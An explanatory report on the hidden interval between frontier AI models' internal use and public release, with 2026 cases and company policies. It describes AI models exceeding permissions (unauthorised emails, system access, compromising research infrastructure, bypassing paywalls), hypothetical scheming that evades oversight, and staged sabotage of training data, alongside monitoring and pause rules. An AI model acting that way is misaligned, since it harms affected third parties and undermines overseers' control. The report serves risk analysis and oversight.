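# The hidden interval between building a frontier AI model and releasing it

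## What the interval is and how to date it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their employees use each new model before the public does. They write code with it, run experiments with it and look for its faults. The interval is the time from a model's first real use inside the company to its public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, puts it at "weeks or months". During the interval, most outsiders can neither use the model nor examine it. For some models the interval never ends, because the company never releases them.

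The interval runs from the date a model is built to the date it is released. Both dates are hard to pin down, so even a well-documented case gives several possible lengths.

### From pretraining to public release

A model begins with pretraining. A neural network works through an enormous body of text, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the network until it predicts fairly well what comes next. These numbers are the weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic had built by April 2026, the company used material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the document on a model's tests and safeguards that companies usually publish at release.)

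Post-training comes next. Developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples and rewarding the behaviour they want. Anthropic aims for the behaviour described in its published "constitution".

A model has no clear finish date. Engineers save snapshots at various points in training and keep variants alongside the main version. One variant, the "helpful only" version, lacks the safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits) that restrict what a model does or for whom. Testers want this version because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Company staff run most of the tests, and outside groups, including government bodies, run others. The company then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which protections. It may also write a risk report arguing that the remaining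 risk from its models is acceptable.

At some point in this process, the developer starts using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development by whether the system already performs tasks and generates value. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, and statutes call it "internal use". A limited release may follow, which gives access to selected outside organisations, or trusted partners, but not to the public. Public release means that anyone can use the model by signing up, paying or downloading it.

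Outsiders can see very little of this. Website operators can recognise visits from the crawler that collects Anthropic's training data, but they cannot tell from a visit which model the data will train, or when. Snapshots, in-house tests and internal deployment leave no public trace unless the company publishes one. External testers and trusted partners see a version of the model, though often not the version that staff use. Independent researchers cannot question the model and check the company's description against its answers until it is publicly released.

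### One set of weights, two configurations

The version of a model that staff use may behave very differently from the version the public later gets, even when both have the same weights. The table summarizes Kwon and Casper's comparison of the two configurations.

| | Public configuration | Internal configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards; sometimes a helpful-only version that complies with any request |
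| Access | Metered and logged, through fixed interfaces with narrow permissions | Staff can rewrite the model's standing instructions, change its tools and let it direct other AI systems |
| Reach | Little contact with the company's own data or machines | Company code and servers, and the ability to start training runs |
| Typical work | Tasks for customers | AI research, analysis of user behaviour, company strategy |
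| Change over time | Distinct versions, which customers need to stay stable | Continuous retraining and integration, without natural checkpoints |
| Signals to outsiders | User reports, independent research, press coverage, scrutiny by rivals | None, unless the company discloses something |

The right-hand column describes what internal deployment permits. Kwon and Casper assembled it from public statements and earlier research, and a given company may do only some of what it lists. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) allows a partial check. It reports that staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and the safeguards on other models, often as an autonomous agent and sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was assessing, so Anthropic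 did not rest its safety case on limited access.

The differences are easier to see in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one set of weights in two configurations. Fable 5, the public one, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect certain subjects. When a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and provides it only to vetted partners.

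Another of Fable 5's classifiers blocks help with frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or the infrastructure for large training runs. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up rival developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The public version therefore can't be used for some of the work that Anthropic most values the internal version for. Before release, Anthropic's own staff had been using the new model extensively for research and engineering. In one session the company describes, the model built tools for an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models), ran the experiment and reported graded results. In another, it monitored the launch of a change to Anthropic's live systems.

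The internal sessions from which Anthropic drew its examples of typical use included both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so employees did not always work with the less restricted configuration. Safeguards have also been missing for contractors, who are neither staff nor ordinary customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Because access ranges from internal to public, a description of a model's safeguards should state whose access it covers.

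### Dating Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published an exact start date for Mythos Preview. Because early signs in training suggested a large jump in capability, the company for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff at large use the model, to check that it would not damage internal systems. The review went well, and on 24 February 2026 employees received what the company calls the first early version. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, published the system card and said it would offer access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

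The length of the interval depends on whether Fable 5 counts as the release of Mythos Preview. Strictly speaking, it does not, because Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of "a new large language model". Its launch announcement calls Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview, comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. On Anthropic's internal index of general capability, the new model scores 161.3 and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scores 158.9, with error ranges that overlap heavily. The two models are roughly equal in strength, but the public received only the new one.

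| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026: staff begin using Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026: announcement and limited release | 42 days |
| 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026: public release of Fable 5, a newer model of similar strength | 105 days |
| 24 February 2026 | Public release of Mythos Preview itself | No end date; about four months and still running in late June 2026 |
| First internal use of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (no published date) | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |

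Commentators have used different rows without always saying which. Maheshwari and colleagues give a figure of at least six weeks before the announcement, which is the first row. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) treats Fable 5 as the public version of the model that Anthropic had held back in April. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the interval at "4 months and counting". It argues that giving a few partners access is not public deployment and misses most of its benefits.

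The third row shows how long a particular set of weights was in private use. The second shows how far the public lags behind the company in what it can do with AI, though 105 days is too short for some purposes. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8, so the public's wait for that skill did not end on 9 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* notes that a US export control order suspended access to both new models the following week. Anthropic later restored access.

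The start date also needs some care. The model became generally available to staff on 24 February, but whoever carried out the 24-hour review had been running it before then. The staff release was also an early version, whereas most of the test results in the April system card come from the final snapshot, so employees in the first weeks were not using quite the same model that the company documented. Anthropic is the only source for the date, since nothing visible from outside marked it.

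### An older case and a later one

GPT-4, the successor to the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, shows how much the choice of starting event matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, and Guzman (2023) reported the launch that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. The interval from the end of training to public release was therefore between 195 and 225 days, depending on the day in August when training ended.

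Comparing this interval with the 105 days of 2026 doesn't show that companies now release faster, because the two are measured from different events. GPT-4's interval starts at the end of training, and Mythos Preview's starts at first general use by staff. OpenAI gave no date for first general use by staff, and Anthropic gave none for the end of training. It is also unclear what "finished training" covered. OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting GPT-4, so the weights it released in March may well have differed from those of August.

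In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called "Model 2". Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The interval therefore has no end date. Its start is also uncertain. The risk report covered events up to 15 July, so heavy use had presumably begun by then, at least a month before outsiders learned that the model existed, but how much earlier is unknown.

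Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggest that Model 2 was more than a minor prototype, at least for work inside the company. On Anthropic's general index it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of ordinary progress by his reckoning. On a measure of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, it reached 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal purposes and did not bother to round out its general skills. Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that companies would use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire lifespan. Such a model has no interval to measure, and the useful questions are when its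 use began and what staff use it for.

### Why start dates are rare

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and retrospective risk reports periodically, but neither is timed to the first day of internal use. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the month its staff began using Mythos Preview, but the most capable model discussed in that report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. The company disclosed the start date, 24 February, six weeks later, probably only because it wanted to explain its new 24-hour review.

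Competition gives companies a reason to keep start dates secret. From a start date and a description of the model, rivals could work out how far ahead a company is and how quickly it turns a trained model into a product. Stix and colleagues expect this kind of secrecy to grow as companies come to rely on their own models for research, and they quote the International AI Safety Report's statement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". There is little direct evidence that competition is the motive. The closest is in the June system card, where Anthropic admits that, for competitive reasons, it cannot be fully open about how much AI speeds up its own research. Extending that motive to start dates is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

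Even a willing company would first have to decide what to date. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously because they have no customers who need stable versions. A research group may have a snapshot for weeks before other departments do, and the model may have changed by the time everyone has access. Anthropic's review separated the people who examined the model from the much larger number who then began to work with it, which gave the company a natural starting date. A company that widens access team by team has no such date, and could defend several different ones as the first day of use.

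## How an unreleased model can cause harm

AI companies built many of their first safety policies around public release. They would test a model before customers got it and hold it back if the results were bad. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is not enough. Crash tests suit cars and clinical trials suit drugs because the main danger falls on the customer. But a company can endanger people who aren't its customers just by storing a powerful model or using it internally. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results.

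METR described three ways a model can cause harm without being released: someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues a goal that nobody intended. Three months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, set aside theft and rogue employees to focus on what happens when a company uses its models for AI research. They feared that people would lose control of the models, or that whoever held them would gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

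A sceptic can reply that the interval is the safest part of a model's life, because the users are employees whom the company knows and whose access it can cut off at once. There are also far fewer of them than a public product would have, so fewer will have bad intentions. These are strong reasons to worry less about misuse by staff, but weaker reasons to worry less about a misaligned model. They offer almost no reassurance once a thief has a copy of the weights.

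### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the dangers into two "threat vectors": a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider, meaning an employee or contractor with privileged access. Under this framework, harm requires three "risk factors" together: means, motive and opportunity. The table gives the question behind each factor and some of the evidence the guide recommends that companies report.

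| | A model acting on its own | An insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can the model do the damage and hide it? Tests of research skill, hacking and covert reasoning | Does the model let the person do more than public models would? Comparisons with public models |
| Motive | Is the model inclined to cause harm? Staged chances to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour | Is the person inclined to cause harm? Vetting, records of security violations |
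| Opportunity | What can the model reach, and who is watching? Permissions, monitoring, security tests | Who has access, and at what level? Access counts, logs |

Either actor could sabotage the company's AI research, use the model for something like developing a biological weapon or launching a large cyberattack, or copy the weights out of the company.

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means, motive or opportunity to cause harm, but the IAPS researchers advise against relying on any one of these arguments alone. The argument that a model lacks the means weakens as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity holds only if people keep attacking the controls to test them. The researchers expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because models sometimes pretend to have the aims their developers want.

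Under the guide, a company should show that its internal use of AI adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already creates. This standard is hardest to meet when an internal model is far more capable than anything on the market, and it becomes easier to meet as soon as a rival releases an equally capable model.

### A misaligned model inside company systems

An unreleased model can cause harm when staff let it work as an agent with access to code, servers or the training of other models. If training has left the model with an aim or habit that its developers did not intend, it may do something harmful during an ordinary task, and the company's monitoring may miss the harm or catch it late.

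Stix and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain how a severe version could develop. A company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference (researchers call this instrumental convergence), so a system that secretly evades the checks completes more work, and training rewards it. After enough rounds, evading oversight becomes a stable habit. Stix and colleagues call the result scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming system might hide copies of itself or alter the software that monitors it.

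Anthropic considers eight ways an unreleased model could cause harm in its risk assessments. According to a review by METR (2026), these include planting backdoors in code, deliberately underperforming on safety research, and keeping a rogue copy of itself running inside the company.

A milder version of this route has occurred. In February 2026 NDTV reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without human permission. More serious cases followed in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company was running them without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude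 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was part of the same episode.

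Some of these models had already been released, including Mythos 5, which had gone to selected partners. But the models in the Anthropic and UK cases ran with safeguards off, which is common inside a developer and rare outside it.

None of these incidents demonstrates scheming. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's analysis concentrates on intentional harm, whereas most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were doing. The IAPS guide has the same bias, since it leaves out unintentional failures. Older rules about human insiders are broader. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that the US government's definition covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". They want agencies to treat AI models the same way. By that definition, insider harm from AI has already happened. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a model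 that blackmails or sabotages in a staged test will not necessarily do so in real work.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. Anthropic argues, in part, that current models are bad at hiding what they do because they reason poorly without writing their reasoning down. Mowshowitz finds that plausible for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He says that models in the faulty evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. In its risk report, Anthropic also disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

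The sceptic is therefore only partly right about cutting access. OpenAI did shut the service down and pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, but it could do so only after someone had discovered the problem.

### Misuse by an employee or intruder

An insider can do serious harm only if the model offers more help than public models do, the insider wants that help, and the company fails to stop the session. Some internal versions comply with any request, which meets the first condition for subjects where the public version refuses. Stix and colleagues suggest that an employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions could also tell it always to act in that employee's own interest, and coworkers who later used the same system might not know. An intruder who stole an employee's login would have the same access as that employee, at least until the company noticed.

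Sceptics have their strongest case on misuse by insiders, because a company can vet its staff, limit the riskiest versions to a handful of people and trace a suspicious request to a name. Still, more people can have access than the word "internal" suggests. The Next Web reported that contractor chats without filters against biological weapons came to 133 million exchanges. The missing filters created an opportunity for misuse, but no one has reported that a contractor used it to work on a weapon, and catastrophic misuse by an insider remains hypothetical.

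Having fewer users lowers the risk only if each user's capabilities stay roughly constant. One employee with a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software might do more damage than many criminals with a weak public model.

### Theft of the weights

Theft has the fewest preconditions. The thief needs only to copy the weights from a server and have enough hardware to run them. The thief can be an outside hacker, a bribed employee or, in theory, the model itself. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The IAPS researchers add that the thief could use the model to speed up their own AI research.

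METR points out that the risk of theft lasts as long as a model's weights exist, even if nobody is running the model. By contrast, a company can end the risk from using a model by no longer using it, and can stop outsiders from misusing a public model through its service by withdrawing it. Training a model is therefore harder to undo than deploying it. The sceptic's points also fail in the case of theft, since a thief is not a known user and the company can't cut off the thief's access.

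The IAPS researchers are less worried about outside hackers. They think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder, so they consider hackers only when an insider helps them. They seem right about the difficulty, since a public model has to run on many more machines, but they leave out the value of what is stolen. A rival state can already rent roughly what it would get by stealing a public model, while stealing a model weeks into its interval would give it something nobody else outside the company has, and whose abilities the company may not yet have finished testing.

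METR argues from this reasoning and does not cite a theft. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model. A careful thief would leave little for the public to confirm, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe. The risk of theft depends heavily on the developer's defences.

### A flaw that passes to the next model

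AI companies now use models to write training data, build practice tasks, grade answers and repair training code. If one of those models is flawed, it can produce flawed material that its successor learns from. The successor then helps train another model, and by then the developers may have no easy way to trace the flaw. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

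A model could do this deliberately. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models acting as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. In a real company, such labels might determine which behaviour the next model learns. These staged scenarios show that a model can behave this way under pressure, but they aren't evidence that one has done so in production.

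Accidents can happen without any such motive, and some have. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch bad intentions. If training penalises the content of that reasoning, a model may learn to leave its intentions out. The IAPS researchers count at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way. Together, the incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic could not tell how much the mistake had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report added a case in which a production training run trained directly on misaligned behaviour. He also describes the July events at OpenAI as an incidental corruption of the training pipeline.

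So faults do enter training, and the same kind of fault can affect several models before anyone corrects it. There is no public evidence yet that a model has passed a harmful aim to a successor it helped to build.

### Research that outruns its overseers

Stix and colleagues also worry about speed. If AI systems do the research, each new system helps to build a better one sooner, and the people responsible have less time to test each system before the next arrives. A short calculation gives a sense of scale. They take it that better algorithms currently make training about three times as efficient each year, and they imagine that AI raises the yearly gain to nine times. After *t* years, efficiency is 9^*t* times its starting level instead of 3^*t*. Since 9^*t* equals 3 when *t* is one half, a year's progress takes six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress. Strictly, it doubles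 the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly gain of 27 times, and a year's progress would take four months.)

For this to happen, AI must be able to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, as well as write code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models on those research skills in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip that AI developers use for training, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, used the same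 coding system under the same limits, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the human standard takes 40 hours to reach a given result and a model takes 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, so it needed roughly 17 hours of computing for every 40 of the human's. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123 including pay. Among leading models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

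Other results from the same experiments are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. The people who made the strongest human attempts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. They found none among the human submissions either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the ratios of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Real research rarely comes with a scoring rule, and TasteVal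 does not test how well models choose problems.

TasteVal also covers only released models. An internal model may be more advanced, as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was on the company's own measure of how far a model can substitute for its researchers. The only figures for such models come from the companies themselves.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In the second quarter a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. AI directs a much smaller share of research. In September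 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The significance of that figure depends heavily on what counts as leading.

Research does not speed up in proportion to code output. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This gain accompanied an eightfold increase in code per engineer. One reason for the gap may be that people still have to check the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding output but lengthened reviews, and that a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic's estimate is also slightly below the doubled speed in Stix and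 colleagues' hypothetical case, which covers only progress in algorithms.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. At the August ratio, a researcher overseeing everything would have to review about 25 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

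On this evidence, AI already does much of the labour of AI research, but progress too fast to oversee is still a forecast. It could happen even while people still do some of the research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not addressing the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

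A company can slow its own research, but restricting one model may not be enough to do so. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

### Power for whoever holds the model

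The last scenario that Stix and colleagues describe could happen even if the model does exactly as it is told. A company uses AI to improve its AI until its private models are far better than anything outside. Because the gains come from software, outsiders see no surge in chip purchases or construction to warn them. The few people who control the models no longer need the cooperation of a large staff who might refuse or talk to the press. They then use the models to make money, sway public opinion or, at the extreme, take over a government. Power could also shift to the company more slowly, without anyone planning it, as officials come to rely on its models for strategic decisions.

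Restricting a model to a few trusted people reduces the chance that one of them is a criminal, as sceptics argue, but it also gives those few people control over whatever the model can do.

Only the early steps of this scenario have any support in the events of 2026. Anthropic's staff had used Model 2 heavily for at least a month before the public learned that it existed, so a company can keep a stronger model secret for a while. But Anthropic described Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, and the company's general index puts the gap at about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the gap, and he presumes that for internal work the model is several releases ahead. Even that is well short of the lead this scenario requires. The seizure of power itself is still supported only by argument. Anthropic has pointed out that even AI that improves itself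 could not hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. That limit would slow a company that gains influence by lawful means, but it would do little against people planning a coup.

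## Deciding whether staff may start using a new model

At some point in training, a model becomes good enough that employees would prefer it to its predecessor. The company then has to decide who may use it, for what work, and which systems it may access. The company might limit use to a few testers, or let all staff talk to the model but give it no access to code or servers.

Deciding whether staff may start using a new model is difficult because much of the evidence about how it behaves at work comes from putting it to work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.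 Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but a short test before internal use might well have missed these behaviors.

A company can't finish all its testing before staff start using a model, but it can widen access in stages and decide which tests must come before each stage. A team that lets the model edit live code overnight needs much more evidence that it behaves well than testers who run it in a sealed environment. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a narrow check of this kind.

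Limits on who can use the model mostly guard against misuse by insiders. For example, a company can reserve helpful-only versions for staff who need them for research, and let their access expire. Limits on the model's tasks and permissions, such as ruling out long unattended projects or cutting off its internet access, guard against harmful actions by the model itself.

The company also needs to know in advance what would make it reverse its decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an unusually concrete rule for pausing a model's work. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause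 the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The rule applies only to a particular job, and OpenAI gives no equivalent for withdrawing a model from staff altogether.

### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treat the decision to let staff start using a new model. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the page still listed version 3.4 as current.

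| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, April 2025; extra conditions announced August 2026 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Requirement before internal use | No general requirement; a published analysis may follow | Adequate safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | A safety case before large-scale internal deployment |
| Capability level | For the later analysis: risks that "significantly exceed" those of models already analysed | "Critical" | Critical capability levels for machine learning research |
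| Who decides or can override | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; no waiver clause, but the board can amend the policy | Leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A corporate governance body judges the safety case |

Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but it doesn't promise to complete a review before staff start using a model. It commits more firmly to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. Anthropic published its risk assessment of Mythos Preview 42 days after staff received the model. Under the present wording, a gap like that need not be a breach, because the 30 days start when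 Anthropic makes the determination, not when staff receive the model. If Anthropic makes a relevant deployment decision between two scheduled risk reports, it must explain the decision in the next report and say whether it still looks reasonable.

Anthropic does more than its policy requires. Besides the 24-hour review, it has a review process before internal deployment, described in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic could end that process without amending the policy, although it has promised to report noteworthy changes to the protections it describes in risk reports.

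Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. From October 2024 it required access controls and monitoring for internal use of models at a set safety level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic replaced that system on 24 February 2026, the day its staff received Mythos Preview. It argues that a developer who pauses alone lets rivals with weaker protections set the pace, and so may make the world less safe. Although this is a serious argument against promising an indefinite pause, it is a poor reason not to promise a review that takes a day.

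Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. One is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. "Highly capable" means that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably doubled the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a combined gain of 9 times, so doubling the rate of progress would bring a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company's models could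 therefore be doing much of its research without triggering the commitment.

OpenAI's rules depend on whether a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level. A model at "High" significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It needs security controls during development, but the other safeguards only have to be in place before deployment. A model at "Critical" opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and it needs adequate safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, recommends what those safeguards should be. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

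In August 2026 OpenAI added conditions for particular models. It now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. For the stronger Astra model, it requires this monitoring for any use with tools. In mid-August many Astra jobs remained paused because staff had not yet moved them to the more secure environments OpenAI now requires. Conditions tied to particular models are easier to apply than a general level such as "Critical", since employees know which model they are running.

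Google DeepMind organises its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), version 3.0 of the framework has separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The rule on large-scale internal deployment concerns the research levels. It therefore appears to let staff use a model without a safety case if the model has reached only a cyberattack level, though such a model might be able to do a lot of damage on a company network. Still, Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the three that requires a written safety case before internal use, even if only for some models.

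### What companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies in July 2025 what they required before broad internal deployment. xAI said it had no formal risk management requirements. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had formal requirements, but they were less stringent than those for external deployment. OpenAI referred to its framework, which requires additional safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level or the company forecasts that it will, whether or not the model is released. OpenAI said it had no such model.

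The institute also offered a list of safeguards to tick. xAI ticked one, logging all inputs and outputs of internal models and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI ticked five, including live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs. OpenAI referred to its previous answer. A company can tick a box without showing that the safeguard works, so Zhipu AI's longer list is only weak evidence that it was the most careful of the three.

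In December the Future of Life Institute published a new round that also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company reported the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment, and another still had no formal requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI repeated its July answer. In both rounds at least one company said outside testers had finished their "pre-deployment" evaluations only after broad internal deployment. "Pre-deployment" there meant before public release, and much of the staff may already have been using the model when the testers finished.

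OpenAI's rule for development first applied to a real model in 2026. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made it the first model designated "Critical". OpenAI said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

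In its survey answers, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but by the time it announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, it already suspected that Astra had done so. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply well before staff started using a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

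### Reading a risk report

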